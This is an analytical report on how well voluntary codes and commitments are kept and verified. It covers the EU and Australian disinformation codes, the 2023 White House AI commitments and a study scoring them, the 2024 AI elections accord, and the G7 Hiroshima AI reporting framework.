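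In commitment 41 of the EU code, signatories promised to develop "structural indicators" to measure whether the code was reducing the spread of disinformation, both on each platform and across the EU. The first set was due within nine months of signing, but the working group responsible did not produce a workable proposal in time.

The company TrustLab ran a pilot covering six platforms in three countries, published as *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023). It searched for terms associated with disinformation and measured what share of the results was false or misleading. This allowed comparisons between platforms, but most people come across posts in a personalised feed, not through searches. TrustLab's second pilot, *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2024), sampled 18,385 posts from five platforms in four countries, but it also relied on searches. The European Digital Media Observatory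 (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, proposed a wider set of indicators, which it revised after feedback from experts (EDMO, 2024).

### Good reports and useful programmes

The Observatory also evaluated the companies' reports for the first half of 2024. Its evaluation, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), covered eight commitments on media literacy, research and fact-checking. Two reviewers rated each service's report for completeness and for whether outsiders could verify it. Of the 32 ratings in the summary, only four were "high", and one of those, for TikTok's media literacy work, appears as "partial" elsewhere in the evaluation. Microsoft received "low" ratings on every commitment, though Botan and Meyer say readers should consider the particular risks of its services.

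All four companies described labels, campaigns and partnerships at length but gave little evidence that these changed what users did. TikTok was a partial exception because it published how often people decided not to share a video after seeing a warning.

Botan and Meyer also surveyed 91 experts about how useful the companies' efforts were in practice. The experts' views on support for research did not match the ratings of the companies' reports. TikTok's report was rated "high" on giving researchers access to data, but the experts judged its support for research "poor". Meta's report was rated only "partial" on data access, yet the experts judged its support "excellent".

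This evidence is thin, however, because the survey produced only 35 valid responses on research. Respondents listed 17 collaborations with Meta, two with TikTok and none with Microsoft, so TikTok's grade is based on very few people's experience. The evaluation also can't show whether reporting had improved since early 2023, because Mündges and Park used a different scale and covered far more of the code.

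### The withdrawals of January 2025

The code was by then becoming a "code of conduct" under the DSA, a change that would extend the DSA's yearly audits to the commitments each company had accepted. A company could still reject a measure, but would have to show that its alternative dealt with the risk at least as well.

Before the change took effect, the companies revised their lists. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the new lists with those from 2022. It counted four commitments as measures, for a total of 132.

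| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 |
| Bing | 75 | 33 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 |

The average number of measures per service fell from 77 to 53, or by 31%. This figure understates how much the companies withdrew, because they kept most of the measures on running the code itself, such as maintaining the Transparency Centre and attending meetings. Without those, the average fell from about 45 to 25, or by 44%. Measures on fact-checking fell by 64%.

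The companies gave several reasons:

- **Political advertising:** Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped every measure because they did not allow political ads, or were about to stop allowing them in the EU. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing figures on how it enforced its ban.
- **Fact-checking:** Microsoft argued that the measures were out of proportion to the risks on its services. Google called them neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Search and YouTube, and said that its existing measures were effective.
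- **Media literacy and safe design:** LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" and argued that terms such as "critical thinking" were too vague.

TikTok kept some fact-checking measures on the condition that similar services did the same. Meta kept nearly all of its fact-checking measures. But because it had just announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, it said it would continue to assess whether the measures should apply to Facebook and Instagram. All the companies dropped commitment 27, on the independent body for researchers, although the Observatory had already begun work on such a body.

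Democracy Reporting International, a signatory of the code, found most of these explanations vague or insufficient. It pointed out that LinkedIn had rated the risk of election misinformation as "high" in its 2024 risk assessment and listed work with outside fact-checkers among the remedies. It also argued that a company that bans political ads should still report on how it enforces the ban, especially since politicians had evaded TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. On auditing, it replied that the code's measures were often more specific than the DSA.

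Some of the withdrawals are easier to defend. In 2023, Park and Mündges had themselves recommended that companies either drop measures that did not apply to them or obtain an exemption. It is more honest for a company to commit only to measures it means to follow. LinkedIn's complaint about vague terms has some merit, because a company can't know in advance how an auditor will interpret "critical thinking".

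But this defence is weak for Google's withdrawal from fact-checking. Botan and Meyer had rated Google's reports "high" on both cooperation with fact-checkers and the use of their work, so Google was almost certainly able to report on these measures. The timing suggests that some companies had accepted measures in 2022 partly because breaking them had few consequences. American politics may also have played a part. Democracy Reporting International expected the incoming US administration to push for weaker regulation of technology companies worldwide, and Meta's announcement came less than two weeks before that administration took office.

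### The fact-checkers' verdict and Community Notes

Fact-checkers were more critical of Google's earlier record. In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), EFCSN, a European network of fact-checking organisations, assessed the large platforms' reports on the second half of 2024, the European Commission's fifth round. It found that YouTube had made no effort to integrate fact-checking and that LinkedIn relied on one partner to cover all of Europe. It considered Meta's programme the best in many respects but was deeply worried about its future. EFCSN objected most to companies that dropped commitments they had long ignored but still presented themselves as signatories.

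Google's good rating from the Observatory does not necessarily contradict EFCSN's criticism. Botan and Meyer rated Search and YouTube together, and looked mainly at how well Google had documented its work. Fact-checkers know from experience whether a platform uses their work, but many also depend on platforms for money, so they have an interest in preserving these commitments.

Meta's alternative to fact-checkers is Community Notes, in which users write corrections and Meta publishes those that people with differing views rate as helpful. When Meta began testing the program in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, it announced that the American version had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced over 50,000 notes. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) calculates that this was 0.036 published notes per contributor.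 Meta also said that more than 200 million Americans had seen a note in July, but that figure does not show whether the notes arrived in time or changed anyone's mind. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) cites an analysis that found notes on 3% of flagged Instagram posts, compared with 20.5% on X.

If Meta replaces fact-checking with Community Notes in the EU, the Commission will need better evidence than this to decide whether the notes are as effective.

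### The first reports since legal recognition

The Commission endorsed the code under the DSA on February 13, 2025, and the change took effect on July 1. The signatories had requested the change, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). In March 2026, companies published their first reports under the new arrangement, covering July to December 2025.

TikTok's report contains many figures. The company worked with 13 fact-checking organisations to check more than 13,000 videos, about 70 a day across Europe, and approved more than 130 applications from researchers. Such figures can be valuable. Democracy Reporting International noted in 2025 that the code's reports were the only source showing how many researchers had requested public data under the DSA and how many the companies had refused.

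The report is less informative about how much disinformation TikTok misses. Of the videos caught breaking its rules on misinformation and deception, TikTok removed more than 98% "proactively". Like Facebook's proactive rate, this figure leaves out violations that nobody caught.

Outsiders have begun to fill this gap. A group led by the organisation Science Feedback, which includes three fact-checking organisations and a Spanish university, published its first measurement of structural indicators in September 2025. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), the group collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain by searching for around 100 terms in each language, on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. It then drew 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance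 of selection proportional to its views, and fact-checkers judged each one.

The table shows the share of these posts that contained false or misleading claims. The spring figures also draw on Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*.

| Platform | Spring 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% |
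| YouTube | 8.5% | 12% |
| X | 11% | 11% |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% |

These percentages cover only posts on contested public issues, and half of the search terms, such as "climate scam", often or mostly appear in misleading claims. The figures therefore don't mean that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false, and a different list of terms would have given different results. But Science Feedback used a consistent method for every platform, so its figures are much easier to compare than those in the companies' own reports.

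One aim of the code is to stop people from profiting from disinformation, so Science Feedback's results on advertising revenue are a more direct test of whether platforms follow through. Among YouTube channels large enough to qualify for a share of this revenue, 81% of those that repeatedly spread misinformation appeared to receive it, compared with 90% of credible ones. The gap was wider on Facebook, at 22% compared with 51%. A channel with a poor record may also publish accurate videos, so YouTube did not necessarily break a specific promise each time it paid one. Still, a gap of nine percentage points suggests that YouTube's policy has little effect on these channels.

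There is a similar gap between activity and results in the labelling of AI-generated content. TikTok reported more than 32 million labels on videos in the EU, about 10 million from creators and 22 million under a separate "AI-generated" tag. Science Feedback found that only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation in its samples from all platforms had a visible label. TikTok's total does not show how many videos should have been labelled but weren't.

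None of this shows whether the code reduced disinformation, because Science Feedback has no measurements from before 2022 and the platforms differ too much to simply compare signatories with non-signatories. X, which left the code, had a lower share of misleading posts than TikTok or Facebook, which stayed. But X accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation got about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with similar followings, up from four times in the spring.

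The platforms have also made this research harder than it needs to be. Science Feedback asked all six for a random sample of public posts, citing the DSA's rules on access for researchers, but only LinkedIn provided one. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their data through software tools, which took more work to use. No platform shared private data on payments.

### Australia's industry code

Australia's voluntary code came out of a competition inquiry into digital platforms. DIGI, an industry association whose founding members include Google, Meta, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), developed and administers the code. Signatories publish yearly reports. According to *Twitter withholding Australian disinformation data* (How, 2023), Twitter was the only large company that did not disclose in the 2023 round how much Australian content it had removed.

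The Australian code has a complaints subcommittee whose members are independent of both DIGI and the signatories (UTS, 2023). Its best-known case began on September 26, 2023, when the campaign group Reset Tech Australia noticed that X no longer let Australians report political misinformation. A national referendum on creating an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice to Parliament, was a few weeks away. The group tried to contact X the next day and later complained, according to its *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*.

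The subcommittee found a "serious breach" of the code, according to Information Age, and DIGI removed X as a signatory that November. The case concerned something X had done that anyone with an account could check, so it was much easier to judge than the accuracy of a report. But the decision came after the vote, and removal from a voluntary code was a light penalty for a company that had already left the European one.

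Australia's media regulator, ACMA, assesses the scheme from outside. Its third assessment, ACMA (2024), found that half the signatories had supplied data and commentary on their preparations for the referendum. Google, Meta and TikTok had also responded to the previous assessment by reporting how they dealt with AI. ACMA's criticism led companies to report more, but this does not show that they handled misinformation better. DIGI has supported legislation to strengthen ACMA's oversight of the code.

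## The 2023 White House commitments on AI

The commitments that leading AI developers made to the White House from 2023 had neither a reporting template, as the EU's disinformation code did, nor a complaints committee, as Australia's did. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them. Academic researchers later tried to check, using only what the companies had published, and found evidence for about half of what they looked for. Missing evidence does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promise.

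### The promises and who made them

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

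The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Have staff and outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour from models before release, which developers call red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from hackers and disloyal employees.
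4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are specific enough that a breach would be clear. For example, anyone can see whether a company published a report on a new model. But under the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally" to aims such as protecting children, and it is hard to imagine what would count as a breach.

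The promises about particular models were also narrow. In July they covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Several of the September signatories were not competing at that level, so the July wording might never have applied to them. The second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models more powerful than the signatory's own current best. It also added qualifiers, such as one saying that companies had to give significant attention to each listed danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

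The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The required reports on new models also had to describe red-teaming, but companies did not have to publish anything else about how they kept the commitments. The text set no deadlines or penalties. Companies have since made more voluntary commitments, including the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul in 2024 and the White House accord of September 2026.

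### Turning a promise into a test

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied each one to all 16 companies, for a total of 480 decisions. They used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

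The commitment on model weights became three indicators. One of them comes from a clause about limiting access to "those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to have published evidence that it restricted access to the weights themselves. Restrictions on data or code did not count. These were some of the decisions:

| Company | What the researchers found | Point |
|---|---|---|
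| OpenAI | An internal service controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights | Yes |
| Google | Access controls limit access to necessary staff for business purposes | Yes |
| Cohere | Only authorised staff who need it can use cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools | No |
| Inflection | The company restricts access to data and code | No |

Google received a point and Cohere did not, although the difference between the two cases is small. The researchers' explanation for Google's point does not mention model weights, so Google may have received credit for a general security policy.

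Two researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but about half of the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. All four researchers then resolved the disagreements through discussion. They attribute these mainly to the vague wording of the commitments, and partly to how much detail each company had published.

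### The scores

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. No other company scored above 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cutoff, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it. The average was 53% in the published results and 52% in the paper's abstract.

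| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar tools | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Help with society's problems | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
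| Protection of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 | 11 or 10 |

The last row has two sets of figures because of Palantir. The abstract reports an average of 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 companies at zero. In the detailed tables, however, the researchers give Palantir all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. That raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero.

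Default points also account for much of the high score for watermarks. Eight companies received full marks because their flagship models did not generate sound or images. The other eight still averaged about 84%, so watermarking was a strength. But the default points distort the ranking of companies. Palantir earned seven of its 14 points for promises that did not apply to it. Without those seven indicators, its score would have been 30% instead of 47%.

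The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership earned a company two points for sharing information, but that accounts for only about seven percentage points of the gap. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the July signatories' businesses better. This seems likely, since the White House drew up the original list for companies building the most powerful models.

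### When a zero means silence

A zero means the researchers did not find enough published evidence, so a company that received one may still have acted. IBM and Salesforce, for example, sell services that protect customers against disloyal employees, but neither had clearly stated that it used such protection for its own AI models, so both received a zero. The researchers' entry on OpenAI cites a news article about the company hiring someone to investigate its employees, but OpenAI got no point for detecting insider threats because press reports did not count.

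Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that it is fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the promises were public and prominent and the companies say they support transparency. The rule also treats companies equally, as each can raise its score by publishing more. But for most of the commitments, the researchers were testing for disclosures the companies had never promised to make.

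Security is the hardest commitment to report on publicly, because a company that described its defences in detail would help anyone trying to steal its models. The commitments emphasised model weights because of a real fear of theft. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the head of the National Security Agency had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Wang and colleagues accept that detailed disclosure could help thieves, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably say more without harm.

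That argument is persuasive for basic facts, since a company reveals little by stating that it has a program for detecting insider threats. But such a statement does not show that the program works, and showing that would require details the company should keep secret. An outside assessor with confidential access, like those the GNI uses, could examine the defences and publish a verdict without revealing the details.

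In the sixth commitment, companies did promise to publish the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a model's safeguards. Only five of the 16 companies earned the point for this. Amazon, Google and Meta described their testing methods but not their results. A zero here is better evidence of a broken promise than a zero on security, but it is not conclusive, because the researchers scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was powerful enough to fall within the scope of the commitments.

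### When a point means little

A point can be as hard to interpret as a zero, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children by working with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents it from detecting such abuse there.

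Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI received the point for external red-teaming because they took part in a public challenge in 2023, before they released the models the researchers scored, though the commitment called for a testing regime for all major releases within scope. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

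The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The researchers searched for actions taken since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for things it had done before signing.

The scores also do not show whether the companies' measures made their models safer. A company earns the same point for red-teaming whether it delays a dangerous model because of the results or ignores them. The study is most useful as a record of what each company was willing to say about its promises at the end of 2024.

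### What companies told journalists after a year

In July 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the article, there was evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, rewards for reporting flaws and public reports. Their own results largely agree.

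Other journalists pressed companies on particular promises. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it did not specifically test for this, but did assess its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, a possible precursor. This answer is more useful than most companies' published statements because Meta admitted a gap and gave a reason that outsiders can dispute.

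The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to find flaws but excluded important safety problems, such as "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The commitments were worded so loosely that these programs arguably still complied.

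The two accounts contradict each other on OpenAI's program. Stein-Perlman said that it excluded problems with the company's models, which would break the promise. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for this commitment because it had expanded the program "to include model issues", citing OpenAI's own 2023 announcement. That announcement came before Stein-Perlman's complaint, so a later policy change cannot explain the difference. The researchers' rule against outside sources may have led them to miss a restriction that Stein-Perlman had already noticed.

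Outside reporting also raised doubts about the quality of OpenAI's testing. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in 2024, into one week. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI all three points for red-teaming, but they assessed a later model, o1, so the two findings are compatible. Still, an assessment based only on company documents would be unlikely to reveal a rushed test.

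### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Precision:** Each commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- **Targeting:** Governments should tailor commitments to a particular company or to its role in the industry. It makes little sense to ask a company that doesn't develop models to guard its model weights.
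- **Verification:** Companies should have to publish evidence, for instance in a report six months after signing that lists what they did about each commitment.

The second recommendation has a precedent. In 2024 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse that gave Meta and Microsoft different duties, reflecting the different platforms they run.

These changes would have prevented many of the problems with the researchers' scores. With a precise test for access to weights, Google and Cohere could have known in advance what to publish, and Palantir would not have received points for promises that did not apply to it. A report after six months could also describe what the company was doing before it signed, which would help show whether signing changed its behavior.

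Companies may be less willing to sign precise commitments, as the withdrawals from the EU's disinformation code suggest, and the fifteen that signed in 2023 might have refused a stricter text. But a shorter list of promises that outsiders could check would probably have been more useful than a long one that nobody could enforce.

### The 2024 accord on AI in elections

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, technology companies announced an accord on deceptive AI content in elections, such as fake recordings of candidates. It is a useful comparison because its signatories explicitly promised to be transparent. More than 40 countries were due to vote that year, according to the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with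 AI*, reported that the companies had agreed to take "reasonable precautions".

The 27 signatories made eight commitments, which included assessing their models for risks to elections, detecting deceptive content and educating voters. Another was to inform the public about their efforts, but the accord set no common measures and gave outsiders no way to check. Just Security judged its transparency terms weak compared with the Santa Clara Principles, an existing standard that specifies the figures social media companies should publish, including the accuracy of their automated decisions.

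The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, examined how the companies accounted for themselves. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), they had three opportunities:

| Opportunity | Response |
|---|---|
| Letter from Senator Mark Warner, May 2024 | 85% of companies gave some information |
| Progress update on the accord's website, September 2024 | Fewer than half |
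| Request from the Brennan Center, December 2024 | 12 of 27 |

Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, so companies had more reason to answer him than to answer a research institute. This fits the earlier evidence that a report's readers need some power over the company. Timing may have mattered too, since the Brennan Center wrote only after the American election.

Companies that responded addressed only about two thirds of the commitments on average. Six, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, used all three opportunities to respond. Amazon answered both the senator and the Brennan Center, but neither answer covered its promise to be transparent with the public.

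In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated each company on each commitment as "met", "partially met" or "not met". It combined the three sets of ratings by taking the best one for each commitment, and it accepted everything the companies wrote as true. Companies that had not submitted a report received 65.5% of the "not met" ratings.

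A company's rating depended heavily on what it chose to report. Google earned "met" for educating the public with its reply to Warner, which listed its information panels on elections and a €25 million contribution to media literacy. For the same commitment, it earned "partially met" with its update on the accord's website, which mentioned only general support for media literacy.

X's reply to Warner was vaguer still. It said its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but did not describe what they did. ElevenLabs, which makes software that imitates voices, wrote that it blocked users from generating the voices of active political candidates, according to the company-by-company ratings in Brennan Center (2025). An outsider with an account could test that claim. Adobe explained its approach clearly enough for readers to judge it. It concentrated on labelling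 content at its source and did not rely on tools for detecting AI-generated content, which it considered too inaccurate.

The Brennan Center's ratings are hard to compare with the White House scores, even for the same company. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for watermarks because its models did not generate sound or images. The Brennan Center rated Anthropic only "partially met" on the accord's broader promise to develop protective technology, partly because the company had not mentioned any tool for identifying where content came from. The Brennan Center did have a "not applicable" rating, which it gave the chip designer Arm on four commitments.

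A company's silence is stronger evidence against it here than it was under the White House commitments. A company that ignored all three opportunities to respond had at least neglected an obvious way to keep its promise to inform the public, even if it was working hard to detect fake videos. But neither silence nor a detailed answer establishes whether a company kept the other seven promises. The Brennan Center notes that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. The companies' precautions may have helped, or the threat may have been smaller than they feared.

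The Brennan Center recommends that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society. This would avoid a weakness of both the GNI's assessments and the EU's audits, in which each company chooses and pays its own assessor.

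## The G7's Hiroshima Process reports and companies' own AI progress reports

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has a standard questionnaire for reporting on its voluntary code on advanced AI, which the White House commitments lacked. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to use it to describe how they follow the code, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes their answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each answered it twice. But nobody verifies the answers, and those from the first round were hard to compare.

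### The code and the questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit in Hiroshima. The resulting code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers, such as assessing risks before release, publishing models' limits and investing in security. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the OECD then developed the questionnaire and piloted it in 2024. One stated aim of the questionnaire was to make companies' measures against risk comparable.

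The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk assessment to watermarks. It had no page limit, and most questions took free-text answers. Respondents could describe one model, the whole company or a mix of both.

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that it is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate answers or acting inconsistently with them. Since its staff don't look for such cases, someone else would have to report them. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

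### Who reported and who did not

Twenty-five organisations published reports in 2025, ranging from OpenAI and Amazon to a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory. The OECD's list shows 35 more reports between October 2 and November 19, 2026. Sixteen of the original 25 reported again. Amazon, SoftBank and seven others did not, although the rules call for a new report at least every 12 months.

Meta and xAI have never reported, and neither has the French developer Mistral AI, which had pledged to. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in May, it named more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete it. By November 19, only about 20 of them had published a report, even though filling in a questionnaire is a much easier promise to keep than most of those in the code. The OECD accepts reports at any time, but it had encouraged organisations to submit by September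 1 so that it could include their reports in its next review.

### What the first answers contained

The OECD (2025) announced that its analysis of the first 20 reports showed leading developers "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The OECD had not verified the reports, so they showed only that developers said they were taking such steps.

According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, larger technology companies described more advanced ways of evaluating risks, and developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Few organisations outside the large companies used watermarks or similar tools. The summary gives no counts for these practices and acknowledges that the reports are sometimes hard to compare.

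Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others. Most of the researchers are from two American policy organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

| Feature | Reports |
|---|---|
| Length | 9 to 60 pages |
| Scope | 13 on the whole company, 10 mixed, 1 mainly on particular models |
| Point of view | 8 as a developer of AI, 6 as a user of it in products or services, 10 mixed or other |
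| Heavy use of links to other documents | About a third |
| Answers that refer back to earlier answers | About a third |

Company size and model power do not fully explain the differences in report length. According to the study's appendix, Microsoft's report was 60 pages, OpenAI's 30 and Google's 28. Anthropic's was 10 pages, the same length as the report from ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company.

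Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate measures they had taken from ones they were planning or trying out. They described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results that would show whether the programmes worked. This was partly because many items on the questionnaire covered only whether an organisation did something.

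The reports also don't show whether companies would have acted the same way without the G7's voluntary code. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that respondents emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company may therefore present something it does because of EU law as evidence that it follows the code.

### Two answers to the same question

The first question asks how an organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks".

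One answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence that directs readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. Of the report's 39 answers, 33 do little more than this.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in about 300 words. OpenAI says it rates how capable its models are of causing serious harm. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. OpenAI lists eight areas of concern, including privacy, bias and help with cyberattacks or biological attacks. It also classifies risks as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable.

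OpenAI's answer is the more useful of the two. But in it OpenAI does not explain what separates a "High" model from a "Critical" one, or how much risk it would accept, so a reader could not use the answer to check whether the company had followed its own rule.

Anthropic's approach avoids repeating text, and its website may contain as much detail as OpenAI's answer. However, Anthropic can change those pages at any time, so a reader who follows the link a year later may not find what the company was saying in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations answer in the report itself, even if they have to copy the text from elsewhere.

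### Promises, activities and figures

Companies also report on AI in formats they design themselves, so they choose which questions to answer as well as how to answer them. Google and Microsoft publish annual reports on responsible AI, and Anthropic's Transparency Hub groups many of its practices under the heading "Voluntary Commitments".

A reader of this kind of report can separate promises that someone has tested from lists of activities and from figures without a baseline. OpenAI's answers to the G7 contain all three, and the company had almost as much freedom in writing them as it would have had in a report of its own.

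| Kind of statement | Example from OpenAI's report | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Promise with outside testing | Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo, tested the o1 model, and OpenAI published findings | Assurance that this will happen for later models, since OpenAI reports such findings only "where possible and relevant" |
| Promise without a test | A model rated "High" must have sufficient safeguards before release | A case in which the rule delayed or changed a release |
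| Activity | OpenAI contributes to the work of eight standards bodies and industry groups | What those contributions achieved |
| Figure without a baseline | More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o | The numbers for earlier models, and how many flaws the testers found and OpenAI fixed |

Most of OpenAI's answers about risk describe activities. These can be valuable, and outsiders can confirm some of them, such as rewarding people who report flaws. But the company can report more activities every year without its models becoming any safer.

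The figures on GPT-4o also show that a correct report can leave out something important. OpenAI wrote that outside testers had access to versions of the model for several months before release. It did not mention employees' complaints, reported by *The Washington Post* in 2024, that the company had compressed its internal testing of the model into a week. Both accounts may be true, because outsiders could have spent months on early versions while employees had only days for the final checks. A reader who saw only OpenAI's account would probably conclude that the company had not rushed its testing.

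Companies that choose what to report also tend to leave out some of the most serious risks. Saeri and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly listed. As with the White House scores, a company that doesn't mention a risk may still be acting on it.

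### The case for flexible reporting

The companies have reasonable arguments for keeping the G7's questionnaire flexible, since the same form has to suit a school, a telephone company and a frontier model developer. TELUS Digital, for instance, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Requiring such an organisation to give figures on model training would produce meaningless answers or discourage it from taking part.

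Participants told the OECD that the exercise had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. Companies can gain these benefits even if outsiders cannot compare the results. Large companies also want to avoid answering similar questions repeatedly. Amanda Craig, who works on AI policy at Microsoft, said the framework could streamline reporting and help align what different bodies expect.

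Participants objected most strongly to any ranking of the reports. They argued that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. A company that admits a weakness might rank below one that writes vaguely about its strengths.

The argument from diversity is strong for the framework as a whole but weak for the largest AI developers, because they are similar enough to answer many of the same detailed questions. Bogen and colleagues observe that companies under intense public scrutiny, with the most capacity to give details, sometimes gave fewer. They also suggest that companies may resist closer comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

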